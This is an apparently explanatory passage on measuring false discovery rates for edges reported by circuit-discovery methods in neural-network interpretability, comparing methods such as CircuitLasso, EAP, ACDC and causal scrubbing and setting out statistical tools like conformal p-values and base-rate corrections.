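Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until the interchange and strictness tests succeeded on every validation input. They measured how often the answer changed when they replaced a single component's activation with its value on another input. Replacing an idle component's activation changed the answer at most 9% of the time in any network, and practically never in 12 of the 16. Replacing that of a circuit component changed it at least 13% of the time, except in the network that copies its input, where at least one labelled component had no effect. In networks trained without the strictness penalty, idle components often had large effects.

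Mean ablation gave similar results, but zero ablation did not. In a network that compares the frequencies of opening and closing tokens, zeroing a typical idle component changed 75% of the outputs. In a network that detects spam, zeroing the circuit's own components changed nothing, while zeroing one of the idle components changed 10% of the answers. Under the strictness penalty, an idle component can still contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. The labels are therefore reliable for claims about swapping activations between inputs, but not for claims about zeroing them.

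When all the idle components were replaced with their averages, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. If those components contributed only constants, accuracy would not have changed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing many components at once produces activations that don't normally occur in the network. Redundancy could also explain the drop, because the original training replaced one idle component at a time, so two that did the same job would both have appeared idle. For 69 later networks, the training replaced a random selection of idle components together to discourage this redundancy.

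The labels are more certain for components than for edges. An edge to or from an idle component has almost no effect on the output, so its label is well supported. The label for an edge between two components of the circuit comes from the program, and no test of that edge confirms it. Training compares only final outputs, so an extra edge could remain if its effect cancelled along another route.

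### False edges in 16 networks

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the 16 main networks to compare its own method, CircuitLasso, with two that rely on gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks edges by the attribution score. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted input, which reduces the error from saturation. CircuitLasso records the activations of all components without intervening on any, and uses linear regression to predict each from the earlier ones. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the method reports the rest as edges. It took about 16 seconds per network, compared with 34 for EAP and 49 for EAP-IG.

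CircuitLasso reported 0.44 false edges per network on average, EAP-IG 0.54 and EAP 0.85. Yin and colleagues call these false-positive rates, but they are counts. Turning them into a false discovery proportion also takes the number of reported edges, which follows from their results for each network:

reported edges = true edges − missed edges + false edges.

The 16 networks have 53 true edges in total. Averaged over three trials, CircuitLasso missed 30.3 of them and therefore found 22.7. It also reported 7 false edges, which makes 29.7 reported edges, of which 24% were false. The same calculation for all three methods gives:

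| | CircuitLasso | EAP-IG | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| False edges per network | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Missed edges per network | 1.90 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| True edges found, out of 53 | 22.7 | 26.7 | 17.3 |
| False edges in all 16 networks | 7.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| False share of all reported edges | 24% | 25% | 44% |
| False share averaged over networks | 11% | 15% | 30% |

The last row estimates the FDR for a network drawn at random from a collection like this one. It counts an empty list of reported edges as zero, as the definition of the FDR does. The figure in the row above is higher because it gives more weight to networks with many reported edges, and one of those networks has most of the errors.

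The ranking of methods can even depend on how a study scores networks in which a method reports no edges. Yin and colleagues give these networks a precision (the true share of reported edges) of zero, as if every claim had been false. CircuitLasso reported no edges in three networks, which lowers its average precision to 0.71, compared with 0.85 for EAP-IG. Reading these averages as false shares of 30% and 15% would therefore overstate CircuitLasso's share.

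Two networks account for all of CircuitLasso's false edges. One classifies the trend in a series of numbers, and the other extracts the unique tokens from a text. Without them, the share of all reported edges that are false would be 0% for CircuitLasso, 6% for EAP-IG and 26% for EAP. The results barely vary between repeated trials, so the sample is effectively 16 networks. That is enough to suggest that EAP reports more false edges than the other two methods, but not to show which of those two is better.

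The benchmark may be responsible for some of the errors. On the trend task, each method reported two false edges and missed all three true ones, although CircuitLasso works very differently from the others. The network could be hard, or its edge labels could be wrong. No method found both edges in any of the nine networks that have only two, which also suggests a common cause, perhaps in how the comparison counts edges. EAP may also be at a disadvantage because its scores depend on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that training to perfect accuracy had left these very small.

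Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's. The FDR doesn't count missed edges, and its low values here came with a power of only 33% to 50%. Each method has a setting that controls how many edges it reports, and the table's figures are for one setting per method. A setting that reports more edges would find more true ones and probably raise the FDR.

Strict training pushes idle components towards being constant, and a constant doesn't correlate with anything. These networks are therefore less likely than a language model to contain components that are correlated but don't influence each other. This may explain why CircuitLasso, which relies on correlations, has a surprisingly low count of false connections.

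### Causal scrubbing on synthetic graphs

A researcher can also write down a small computation, without any network, and check whether a test rejects false descriptions of it. The forum post *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* does this for causal scrubbing, a test of whole hypotheses about what a model computes. The test replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements shouldn't change the model's average loss, which measures its errors on the task.

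In the first experiment, the computation added four digits in a fixed order, and 24 hypotheses covered every possible order. Causal scrubbing ranked these hypotheses sensibly. The correct one had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels, and the loss generally rose with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

Causal scrubbing failed when the model itself made errors. In one example, the input is two random bits, and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that the model returns the second bit. To test this, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit fixed and draws the first at random. The model is still wrong half the time, so the hypothesis passes. The test has accepted an edge that doesn't exist, from the second bit to the output, and missed the real edge from the first bit.

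The cancellation is clearer in the second example. The task is to add a list of numbers, the last of which is −1 or +1, and the model always returns 2 too much. The false hypothesis is that the last number has no influence on the output. Redrawing that number leaves it unchanged half the time, so the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases the error falls to 0, and in another quarter it rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis passes. Comparing each new output with the original output for the same input would have revealed the influence, since half the outputs change by 2.

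The post recommends looking at individual inputs for this reason. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two algorithms that give the same results, such as two ways of sorting a list, unless the hypothesis describes their intermediate steps. These constructed examples show that false hypotheses can pass, but the post makes no claim about how often this happens in trained networks.

### Exact patching as a check on attribution scores

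Nobody knows the full circuit in an ordinary trained network, but a researcher can still measure the exact effect of a patch and use it to check an estimate that takes less computation. Zhang and Wang (2026) did this in *When Attribution Patching Lies* for attention heads and MLP components in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

Let δ be the change that the patch makes to a component's activation a, and let M be the outcome, here the log-probability of the correct token. The true effect is

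M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The first term, the gradient times the change, is the attribution score. H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes with the activation. The second term is usually the main error in the score, and it takes only one extra backward pass to compute.

Most of that curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The local curvature, at the patched component, was 2 to 66 times smaller than the total and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the scores with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

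Zhang and Wang measured error on the five components with the largest exact effects, dividing the average error by the range of the true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69%. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error from 18% to 3%. For tasks about facts, the error was between 42% and 69% before the same correction and between 32% and 64% after it. In Pythia-410M, correcting in a single step increased the error on the indirect-object task from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for the approximation. With five steps, the error was 18%.

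Some of these results can be restated as shares of false discoveries. For a task about comparing years in GPT-2 small, 70% of the top five heads by attribution score were also in the exact top five, so 30% of claims that a head was among the five most influential were false. The correction reduced this share to 17%. For the indirect-object task, the top 20 heads by attribution score included 95% of the exact top 20. The two lists are the same length, so the other 5% of the heads chosen by attribution score were false discoveries. Head 4.11, which belongs to the published circuit, was missing from the attribution list. It ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by attribution score, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised it to 12th.

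A reliability score helps decide which estimates to correct. The score is the size of the second term divided by the size of the first, so a value near 1 means the correction could be as large as the estimate. In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all estimates, but only 36% of the flagged ones were wrong by that much. False alarms use extra computing time but don't produce false claims, since a flag only leads to a more accurate measurement.

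Exact patching establishes less about the true connections than a compiled network does, because its number is right only for a particular pair of inputs and a particular kind of patch. Noising and denoising can give very different numbers, as with head 9.9. Zhang and Wang also tested components, not edges. To validate a single edge, a researcher would need path patching as the reference.

### Perturbing features in attribution graphs

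Researchers at Anthropic use interventions to check maps of how features influence each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a separate network to imitate a language model's MLP layers with sparse features. They then replaced the MLPs with these features, froze the attention weights at their values for one prompt, and added a correction for the remaining errors. On that prompt, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model. The direct effect of one feature on another is now a simple product,

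edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t),

and a diagram of the strongest edges is called an attribution graph.

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs without using the same mechanisms, so an edge can be real in the replacement and absent in the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph shows separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but kept the tens digit, as expected if the paths are separate. The new last digit, 8, is the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

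Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the earlier feature changed the later one in the original model, so the graph is a good guide to which influences are strong. Making the same change in both models had effects one layer later that pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, which makes long chains of edges less trustworthy than short ones.

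None of these numbers is an FDR, because none measures how many reported edges have effects too small to matter. The influence of one feature on another is also summed over all paths between them, so confirming it doesn't confirm a direct edge. The perturbation experiments froze attention, as the graph does, so they can reveal false edges in the graph but not influences that work by changing where the model attends.

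### Scoring against hand-traced circuits

Before InterpBench, researchers mostly judged search methods by whether they recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues evaluated their algorithm ACDC this way in 2023. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the graph. For each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much this increases the distance between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. If the increase is less than a threshold τ, the algorithm permanently removes the edge.

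They treated the published circuit as correct and calculated the true positive rate (another name for power) and the false positive rate for each τ. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for many values of τ gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

The five test cases were the indirect-object and year-comparison circuits in GPT-2 small, a circuit for Python documentation in a smaller model, and two Tracr programs. ACDC had a larger area under the curve than two rival methods on three of the five, but its results depended heavily on the settings. It did poorly on both Tracr programs when it patched with corrupted activations, but recovered the circuits perfectly at every threshold when it patched with zeros, presumably because the unused activations in a compiled network are already zero.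 In InterpBench, by contrast, zeroing was the misleading intervention.

Calculating the FDR from a ROC curve also requires the base rate. The hand-traced indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges in a graph of about 32,000. A hypothetical method that kept half of those 1,041 edges, with a false positive rate of 1%, would report about 520 true and 310 false edges, so 37% of its reported edges would be false. Conmy and colleagues give the false share directly in one case. All 68 edges that ACDC kept for comparing years were in the hand-traced circuit for that task, so none was false by that standard.

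Circuits traced by researchers are a weak standard, though. Conmy and colleagues warn that the tracers probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. Comparing a search method's results with these circuits may therefore count real edges as false and unnecessary ones as true. If the method uses the same kind of patching as the tracers, it may also repeat their mistakes, which would make the share of false edges look too low.

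Tests on networks with known circuits can reveal differences between methods that hand-traced circuits did not. In a 2023 comparison, ACDC performed about as well as subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. On the 16 main InterpBench networks, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC had clearly larger areas under the curve than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), though it was not significantly better than EAP-IG. Errors in the hand-traced circuits may have hidden the difference in 2023, but that comparison also covered only a few tasks, and most of its networks were of a different kind from InterpBench's.

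## Estimating the rate from validated cases

Testing a method on networks with known circuits measures how often it errs on those networks, but a researcher who has scanned GPT-2 small wants to know how many of the edges reported there are false. The most direct way to estimate this is to draw a random sample of the reported edges and check each one with a more trusted test, such as path patching on many more sentence pairs.

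### Checking a random sample of reported edges

If 35 of 100 edges drawn at random from a list prove false, the estimated false share of the list is 35%, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 45%. This is an estimate of the false discovery proportion of that one list, not of the FDR, but the proportion is more useful to anyone about to rely on the list. The estimate needs no p-values or null distribution, and it is valid even if the edges share heads or sentences, because it relies only on the randomness of the researcher's draw.

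The trusted test may leave some edges undecided because their confidence intervals include the minimum effect δ. If 5 of the 100 were undecided and 35 were false, the researcher could count the 5 first as true and then as false, and report an estimate of 35% to 40%.

The textbook formula for the interval is

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n),

where f is the false share in the sample and n is the sample size. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that it is erratic. With samples of 100, the nominal 95% interval contains the true share 95.2% of the time if that share is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. The formula does worst near 0% and 100%. For samples of up to 40 they recommend either of two alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which in its simplest form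 adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the textbook formula. For 35 out of 100, it uses 37 out of 104 and gives 26% to 45%.

If none of 20 edges is false, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. A better bound comes from asking how large the true share f could be if a clean sample still had a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − f)²⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.14.

The true share could therefore be as high as about 14%. This bound comes from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains that the interval has at least its stated coverage for every possible true share and is usually wider than necessary. Showing that fewer than 5% of the edges are false by this method requires a sample of 59 edges with no false ones. Someone who stops validating as soon as the results look good needs a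 confidence sequence instead.

### Why famous circuits are not a random sample

Researchers more often check a method against well-known circuits. *MechRL* (2026) trains agents to search for circuits. It measures the fraction of a published circuit's components that the agents recover, and treats recovery as evidence that they found the real mechanism. This fraction estimates power but not the false share, since a method that reported every edge in the network would recover everything. *MechRL* also checks that ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour and that random circuits of the same size don't reproduce it. A circuit with useless edges added could pass all these checks, although *MechRL* separately favours smaller circuits.

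In the running example, the scan reported 546 edges, of which 76 were real. Suppose that 20 of the 76 belong to a published circuit and that the researcher validates only those. None proves false, so the formula above gives an upper limit of 14% for the false discovery rate, when the true rate is 86%. The formula fails because the sample includes only edges that somebody had already found to be real.

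Wang validated the weight-based map of GPT-2 against known circuits because no other method produces a comparable map. The known induction circuits appeared among the strongest couplings between heads, although Wang did not direct the search toward them. This is good evidence for the highest-ranked edges, but most of the 1,051 selected edges rank lower.

Known edges can still be useful if the researcher treats them as a separate group, or stratum. In the example, the 20 published edges need no sampling because their status is already known. A random sample of the other 526 would be about 89% false, so the combined estimate is (20 × 0 + 526 × 0.89)/546, or 86%.

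Stratified sampling also lets the researcher check strong edges more often than weak ones. Suppose the list consists of 100 edges with high scores and 446 with low scores, and the researcher validates 50 of each. If 18 of the first 50 and 49 of the second 50 are false, the plain average is 67%. Weighting each group by its size gives

(100 × 0.36 + 446 × 0.98)/546 ≈ 87%.

More generally, the researcher can give every edge its own chance of selection and divide each false edge's contribution by that chance. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Very small chances produce huge weights and an unstable estimate. Mixing ordinary and targeted draws, as Asiaee does for interventions, prevents this. If 70% of the draws are ordinary, no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The method requires a known, nonzero chance for every edge on the list. Nobody knows the chance that a given edge would have ended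 up in a famous circuit, and for many edges it was probably zero, so reweighting cannot turn a collection of such circuits into a random sample.

Some studies could estimate the false share with almost no extra work. Kramár and colleagues did not assess how common false positives are among components ranked by attribution score, because real patching filters them out afterwards. Anyone who does that filtering only has to count how many candidates fail.

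### Correcting for the base rate

A random sample of reported edges is only informative about that list. To predict the FDR on a new list, researchers can measure a method's false positive rate a and power b on validated edges and combine them with the base rate π of the new candidates:

FDR = (1 − π)a / ((1 − π)a + πb).

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are absent but reported, and the denominator is the share that are reported. For the running example's test, the formula gives about 6% on a validated set with equal numbers of real and absent edges, but 86% when 1% of the candidates are real. *Creating falseness* compares the effect to medical screening, where a positive result is less likely to be right when the disease is rarer.

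In *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, Storey (2003) proved the formula for a fixed threshold. The proof assumes that the candidates are independent and that each is real with the same probability. Every reported edge then has the same probability of being false, however many edges the scan reports, so the average false share equals that probability. The theorem gives the average over studies that report at least one edge, while the ordinary FDR counts empty lists as zero. If a procedure has an FDR of 10% but reports edges in only half of all studies, the average false share in those studies is 20%. In a scan that always reports hundreds of edges, the two rates are the same. For large scans, the formula also holds approximately under some forms of dependence.

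The same formula can be written in terms of odds:

false edges : real edges on the list = ((1 − π)/π) × (a/b).

At a base rate of 1%, the first factor is 99, so a small error in the false positive rate, a, has a large effect on the FDR. A method that reports none of 100 validated absent edges could still have a false positive rate of 3%, and with a power of 80% its FDR could be 79%. To bring its FDR below 10%, a must be below 0.09%, and demonstrating that takes about 3,300 validated absent edges with no false reports.

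Errors in b matter less. *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine*, which applies the formula to genetics, notes that power depends on effect size and must be averaged over all genuine effects. Validated real edges are often unusually strong, so the power measured on them is too high. If the true average power were 50% instead of 80%, the FDR in the running example would rise from 86% to 91%. The base rate of an ordinary network is usually unknown, and estimating it requires the unlabelled candidates.

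### Conformal p-values from absent edges

Validated absent edges can also replace a theoretical null distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new case with n reference cases. For edges, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of validated absent edges that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The reasoning assumes that the new edge, if it is absent, is exchangeable with the validated ones, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. The new edge is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that its p-value is at or below t is at most t. This holds for any distribution of scores, so it doesn't require the bell-curve assumption behind Wang's cut-offs.

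Like the p-values from randomised networks, these p-values have a minimum, here 1/(n + 1), which is 0.005 with 199 validated absent edges. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit for a list of k edges at a target of 10% is 0.1 × k/9,500, which reaches 0.005 only when k is 475, so any list the procedure reports must contain at least 475 edges. For it to report a list, 475 candidates must outscore all 199 validated absent edges, or 950 must outscore all but one, and so on. In the running example, at most 95 real edges and about 47 absent ones would reach the minimum p-value, so the procedure would almost certainly report nothing.

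| Validated absent edges | Smallest p-value | Shortest possible list at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 950 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 475 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 95 |
| 1,249 | 0.0008 | 76 |

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, turned this into a rule. Let m be the number of candidates, α the target FDR, and k the number of real edges that the procedure could detect if the null distribution were known. The researcher loses little power if n is at least about

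m / (α × k).

For 9,500 candidates, a target of 10% and 76 detectable edges, the rule gives 1,250. Their simulations support the rule without any further constant. They also proved that when n is much smaller than m, no procedure based on such a reference sample can both control the FDR and come close to full power for every possible distribution of scores.

The p-values are dependent because they all share one reference sample. If the validated edges happen to have low scores, every candidate looks better than it should. Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence is a positive kind under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid, and that even Storey's correction remains valid. But their proof requires the absent candidates to be independent of each other, which is doubtful for edges that share a head.

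The guarantee is also an average over possible reference samples, and a researcher has only one. For a threshold of 0.005 and 199 validated edges, the actual false positive rate follows a Beta(1, 199) distribution. It averages 0.005 but has a 14% chance of exceeding 0.01 and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.015, in which case more than 140 absent edges would reach the floor instead of 47. A larger reference sample lowers the floor, but the rate at the floor still varies as much relative to its average. The rate is steadier when the threshold is well above the floor. At ten times the floor, it typically varies by about a third of its average. Bates and colleagues also give adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of reference samples. With 1,000 reference cases, the adjustment raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

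### Conformal selection

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) develops a related method that uses validated cases of both kinds. Its main example is drug discovery, where laboratories test some molecules from a library and a model predicts which of the rest are active. In one set of molecules tested against HIV, only 3% were active, and about 80% of the molecules selected by an obvious approach were inactive. That approach computes a 90% prediction set for each molecule, meaning a set of labels that contains the true one 90% of the time, and selects the molecules whose set contains only "active". The 90% is an average over all molecules, so it allows up to 100 errors per 1,000 molecules, even though only about 30 of them are active.

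Applied to edges, conformal selection has four steps.

1. Draw n edges at random from all the candidates, and use careful path patching to determine whether the effect of each exceeds δ.
2. Choose a score that is cheap to compute for every candidate, such as an attribution score or the prediction of a model trained on other data.
3. For each remaining candidate, count the validated absent edges that score higher, add 1 and divide by n + 1. Here n includes the validated real edges.
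4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results.

Jin and Candès proved that this keeps the FDR at or below the target. The random draw in the first step provides the exchangeability, so the edges may depend on each other in any way. A poor score reduces power but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that the method is often too conservative and proposes a version based on likelihood ratios.

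In the running example, conformal selection isn't worth the effort. A researcher would have to validate about 1,100 random candidates to report 76 edges at 10%. Validating all 546 edges that the original test reported takes half as much work and removes every false one. In a much larger graph, conformal selection takes less work. If a million edges had the same base rate, the original test would report 57,500 of them, but the rule of Mary and Roquain would still require only about 1,250 validated edges, because the number of detectable edges grows with the number of candidates. This assumes that a score that takes little compute can pick out most of the real edges at a strict threshold.

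Often the validated cases already exist and were not chosen at random. Chemists, for example, may prefer to test molecules with a particular structure. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, correct for this when the preference depends only on recorded features. If three-quarters of the validated edges end in late layers but only half of the candidates do, each late validated edge gets a weight of 2/3 and each early one a weight of 2. The p-value is then computed by adding up these weights instead of counting edges. Weighting can destroy the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on, so they replace it with a new procedure that has its own proof of false discovery rate control.

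The correction assumes that, among edges with the same recorded features, validated and unvalidated ones are equally likely to be real. If researchers chose which edges to validate on hunches that were often right, and no recorded feature captures those hunches, the weights can't correct for the resulting bias.

### Carrying an error rate to a new model or task

Using the base-rate formula on a new model or task requires four assumptions.

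- "Real" has the same meaning in both places, including the outcome, the rule for corrupting sentences and the minimum effect δ.
- Absent edges are equally likely to exceed the threshold, so a stays the same.
- Real edges have a similar mix of strengths, so b stays the same.
- The researcher knows the base rate among the new candidates.

Conformal p-values computed from absent edges require neither b nor the base rate, but they replace the second assumption with a stronger one, that the old and new absent edges are exchangeable. Exchangeability is hard to defend when the validated edges come from one network and the candidates from another, because edges in the same network share features specific to it. Even a thousand validated edges from a single network don't show how much error rates vary between networks. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (2025) develops methods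 for data grouped in this way.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows how differently the false positive rate and power can behave. It scores attention heads by how selective they are for induction, and counts heads that score at least 50 times a reference level as part of the circuit. That threshold came from Pythia-410M, where ablating all such heads reduced performance on induction to zero. The study first applied it to three larger models without validating it again. Later checks found the best threshold to be 30 to 50 in OLMoE 1B-7B, at least 100 in OLMo 1B, and 10 to 30 in Pythia 1B. In Pythia 1B, three heads met the threshold of 50 and accounted for 94% of the effect, but the full circuit had six heads, so the power was 50% if one counts heads. A much lower threshold of 2, meant for a first screening, transferred better. It was above the 99th percentile of the null scores in all five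 models tested, so the false positive rate was below 1% in each.

A small random sample from the new list can expose a failed transfer. If the transferred FDR of 6% holds for the new list, a sample of 20 edges should contain about one false edge, and it would contain five or more less than 1% of the time. Twenty validations are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, but they can show that 6% is far too low.

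## Adding unlabelled candidates to the estimate

To calculate an FDR from a method's false positive rate and power, the base-rate formula also needs the share of new candidates that are real. The scan's scores contain information about that share, even without labels, because the number of high scores depends on how many edges are real. Unlabelled candidates can also make estimates from a small validated sample more precise.

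Statisticians developed the methods for adding unlabelled candidates to an estimate in fields such as medicine and molecular biology. No published study seems to have used them to estimate an FDR for the edges of a neural network, so the examples here apply the general methods to invented edge counts.

### Recovering the base rate from the scores

Let S be the share of all candidates that score above the threshold. With a base rate of π, power b and false positive rate a,

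S = πb + (1 − π)a.

Validated cases give a and b, and the unlabelled candidates give S. Solving for the base rate gives

π = (S − a)/(b − a).

In the running example, 546 of 9,500 candidates pass, so S is 5.75%. With a at 5% and b at 80%,

π = (0.0575 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01,

FDR = (1 − π)a/S = 0.99 × 0.05/0.0575 = 86%.

The researcher has recovered the 1% base rate and the 86% FDR without determining whether any individual edge in the scan is real. If no edge were real, the method would report 475 edges by mistake. It reported 71 more than that. A real edge has an 80% chance of being reported, compared with 5% for an edge that isn't real, so each real edge adds 0.75 reports on average, and it takes about 95 of them to add 71.

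Even if a and b were known exactly and all edges were independent, chance would move the number of reports by about 20 in either direction, and the estimate of π by about 0.3 percentage points. Validating about 1,000 randomly chosen candidates would give the same precision. The true uncertainty is larger, because edges that share a head tend to score high or low together, and because a small error in a causes a large error in the estimate of π. If S falls below a, the formula gives a negative base rate, which the researcher should read as zero.

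A stricter threshold usually gives a more precise estimate of π, since most of the random variation comes from false reports. Suppose half of the real edges exceed a higher threshold but only 0.1% of the absent ones do. About 57 candidates pass it, and the standard error of π falls from 0.3 to 0.12 percentage points. The researcher can then use this π to calculate the FDR of the longer list. But measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.1% takes thousands of validated absent edges.

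The same equation holds for the whole distribution of scores and not just for the share above a threshold. If f₀ is the density of scores among absent edges and f₁ the density among real ones, the density among all candidates is

f(t) = (1 − π)f₀(t) + πf₁(t).

Statisticians call this the two-group model. The probability that an edge with score t is absent is (1 − π)f₀(t)/f(t), the local false discovery rate. Efron's estimates for drug–site pairs with scores near −3 were local false discovery rates. The overall rate of 86% hides a large difference within the list. About 17% of the 57 candidates above the stricter threshold are false, compared with 94% of the other 489. According to *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025), selecting cases by their local false discovery rate gives the most power for a given FDR.

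### When only real edges are known

Researchers often have a list of real edges from a published circuit but no edges known to be absent. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same situation in molecular biology, where databases list molecules known to have some property but don't record whether other molecules have it. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning.

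*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) explains that power is easy to estimate from these data because it is the share of known positives that the method reports. The false positive rate is harder to estimate because there is no sample of negatives. A common shortcut is to treat every unlabelled case as a negative. In the running example, a researcher who knew 20 of the 76 real edges on the list and counted the other 526 listed edges as false would estimate a false share of 96%, when the true share is 86%.

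The FDR can also be written without the false positive rate. Real edges make up πb of the candidates and are all on the list, so their share of the list is πb/S, and

FDR = 1 − πb/S.

*Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows that knowing π is enough to estimate any measure based on counts of right and wrong verdicts, provided the known positives are a random sample of all positives.

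Without further assumptions, however, these data only limit π from above. The share of false reports can't be negative, so S is at least πb, and

π ≤ S/b.

At the original threshold, this gives 0.0575/0.80, or 7.2%. With that value, the FDR formula gives a lower bound of zero, which is useless. At the stricter threshold, 57 candidates and half of the known real edges exceed the cutoff, so there are at most 57/0.5 = 114 real edges, or 1.2% of all candidates. The original test finds 80% of them, which is at most 91. At least 455 of the 546 listed edges must therefore be false, so the FDR is at least 83%.

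No quantity of such data gives an upper bound on the FDR below 100%. Imagine that 45 of the 95 real edges, chosen at random, were in fact absent edges that happen to score like real ones. Every score in the scan would stay the same, and so would the power measured on the known edges, but the FDR would be 93%. If all 95 were absent, it would be 100%. In general, if P is the distribution of all scores,

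P = πP_real + (1 − π)P_absent = (π − γ)P_real + (1 − π + γ)P′,

for any γ between 0 and π, where P′ is a mixture of P_absent and P_real. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly.

*Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) reviews the usual way out, an assumption called irreducibility. For edges, it would mean that the distribution of absent edges is not itself a mixture that includes the distribution of real ones. Garg and colleagues use a more practical version, which requires some range of top scores that contains practically no negatives. Since

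S/b = π + (1 − π)a/b,

the upper bound then equals the base rate. In the example, the top range is not quite pure, and the bound is 1.2% instead of 1%.

A very strict threshold may leave a purer group, but it might keep only 10 candidates and a tenth of the known real edges. A ratio of such small counts is unreliable, and picking the lowest of many unreliable ratios would underestimate π. Garg and colleagues therefore add a margin of error to the ratio at every threshold, choose the threshold with the lowest total, and report the ratio there without the margin.

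Purity is an assumption about absent edges, so known real edges can't confirm it, but a researcher can check it by patching the 57 top-scoring candidates. If 48 proved real, there would be about 48/0.5 = 96 real edges in the network. About 77 of them would be on the longer list of 546, which gives an FDR of 86%. This estimate would use the results of 57 experiments in place of the purity assumption.

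The condition that the known real edges are a random sample is harder to avoid, because the edges of famous circuits tend to be strong. Suppose only 20% of the network's 200 real edges exceed the stricter threshold, but half of the known ones do. About 49 candidates would pass, and the researcher would conclude that there are at most 98 real edges. This upper bound would be less than half the true number, so the lower bound on the FDR would be too high.

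### When only absent edges are known

Validated absent edges give the opposite bound. Since 1 − π is at most 1,

FDR = (1 − π)a/S ≤ a/S.

For the running example, the bound is 87%, the same cautious estimate that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses. The bound requires no knowledge of what real edges look like, and it is close to the true 86% because real edges are rare.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, study this situation for data in which an unknown share of cases differs from a known normal type. Their lower bound on that share is

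π ≥ (S − a)/(1 − a),

which is the earlier formula for π with a power of 100%. In the example, it implies at least 75 real edges. They also proved that no useful upper bound exists without assumptions about the unusual cases, because these can resemble normal ones arbitrarily closely. For edges, this means that a scan can show that a network has real edges but can't rule out many more whose scores look like those of absent ones.

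| Status known for | Base rate | FDR of the 546 reported edges |
|---|---|---|
| Real edges only | at most 1.2% | at least 83% |
| Absent edges only | at least 0.8% | at most 87% |
| Both | 1% | 86% |

Storey's estimate of the share of true nulls follows the same logic, but uses a theoretical distribution of p-values in place of validated absent edges. Madras and colleagues applied it to patterns that their methods had already reported, after testing each one again on fresh queries to get new p-values. They estimated the share of false patterns in two ways, using Storey's method and counting the share of patterns with a new p-value above 0.05.

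A researcher could do the same by patching all 546 reported edges on new sentence pairs. If 470 of them have no effect, about 235 of those will have p-values above 0.5, and doubling that count gives about 470. The data must be new because the edges were selected for their small p-values on the old data. Madras and colleagues warn that this estimate is too high when many claims are badly wrong, as often happens in tests against a minimum effect δ. The share of retests that fail is then the better guide, although it counts a real edge as false if the retest misses it.

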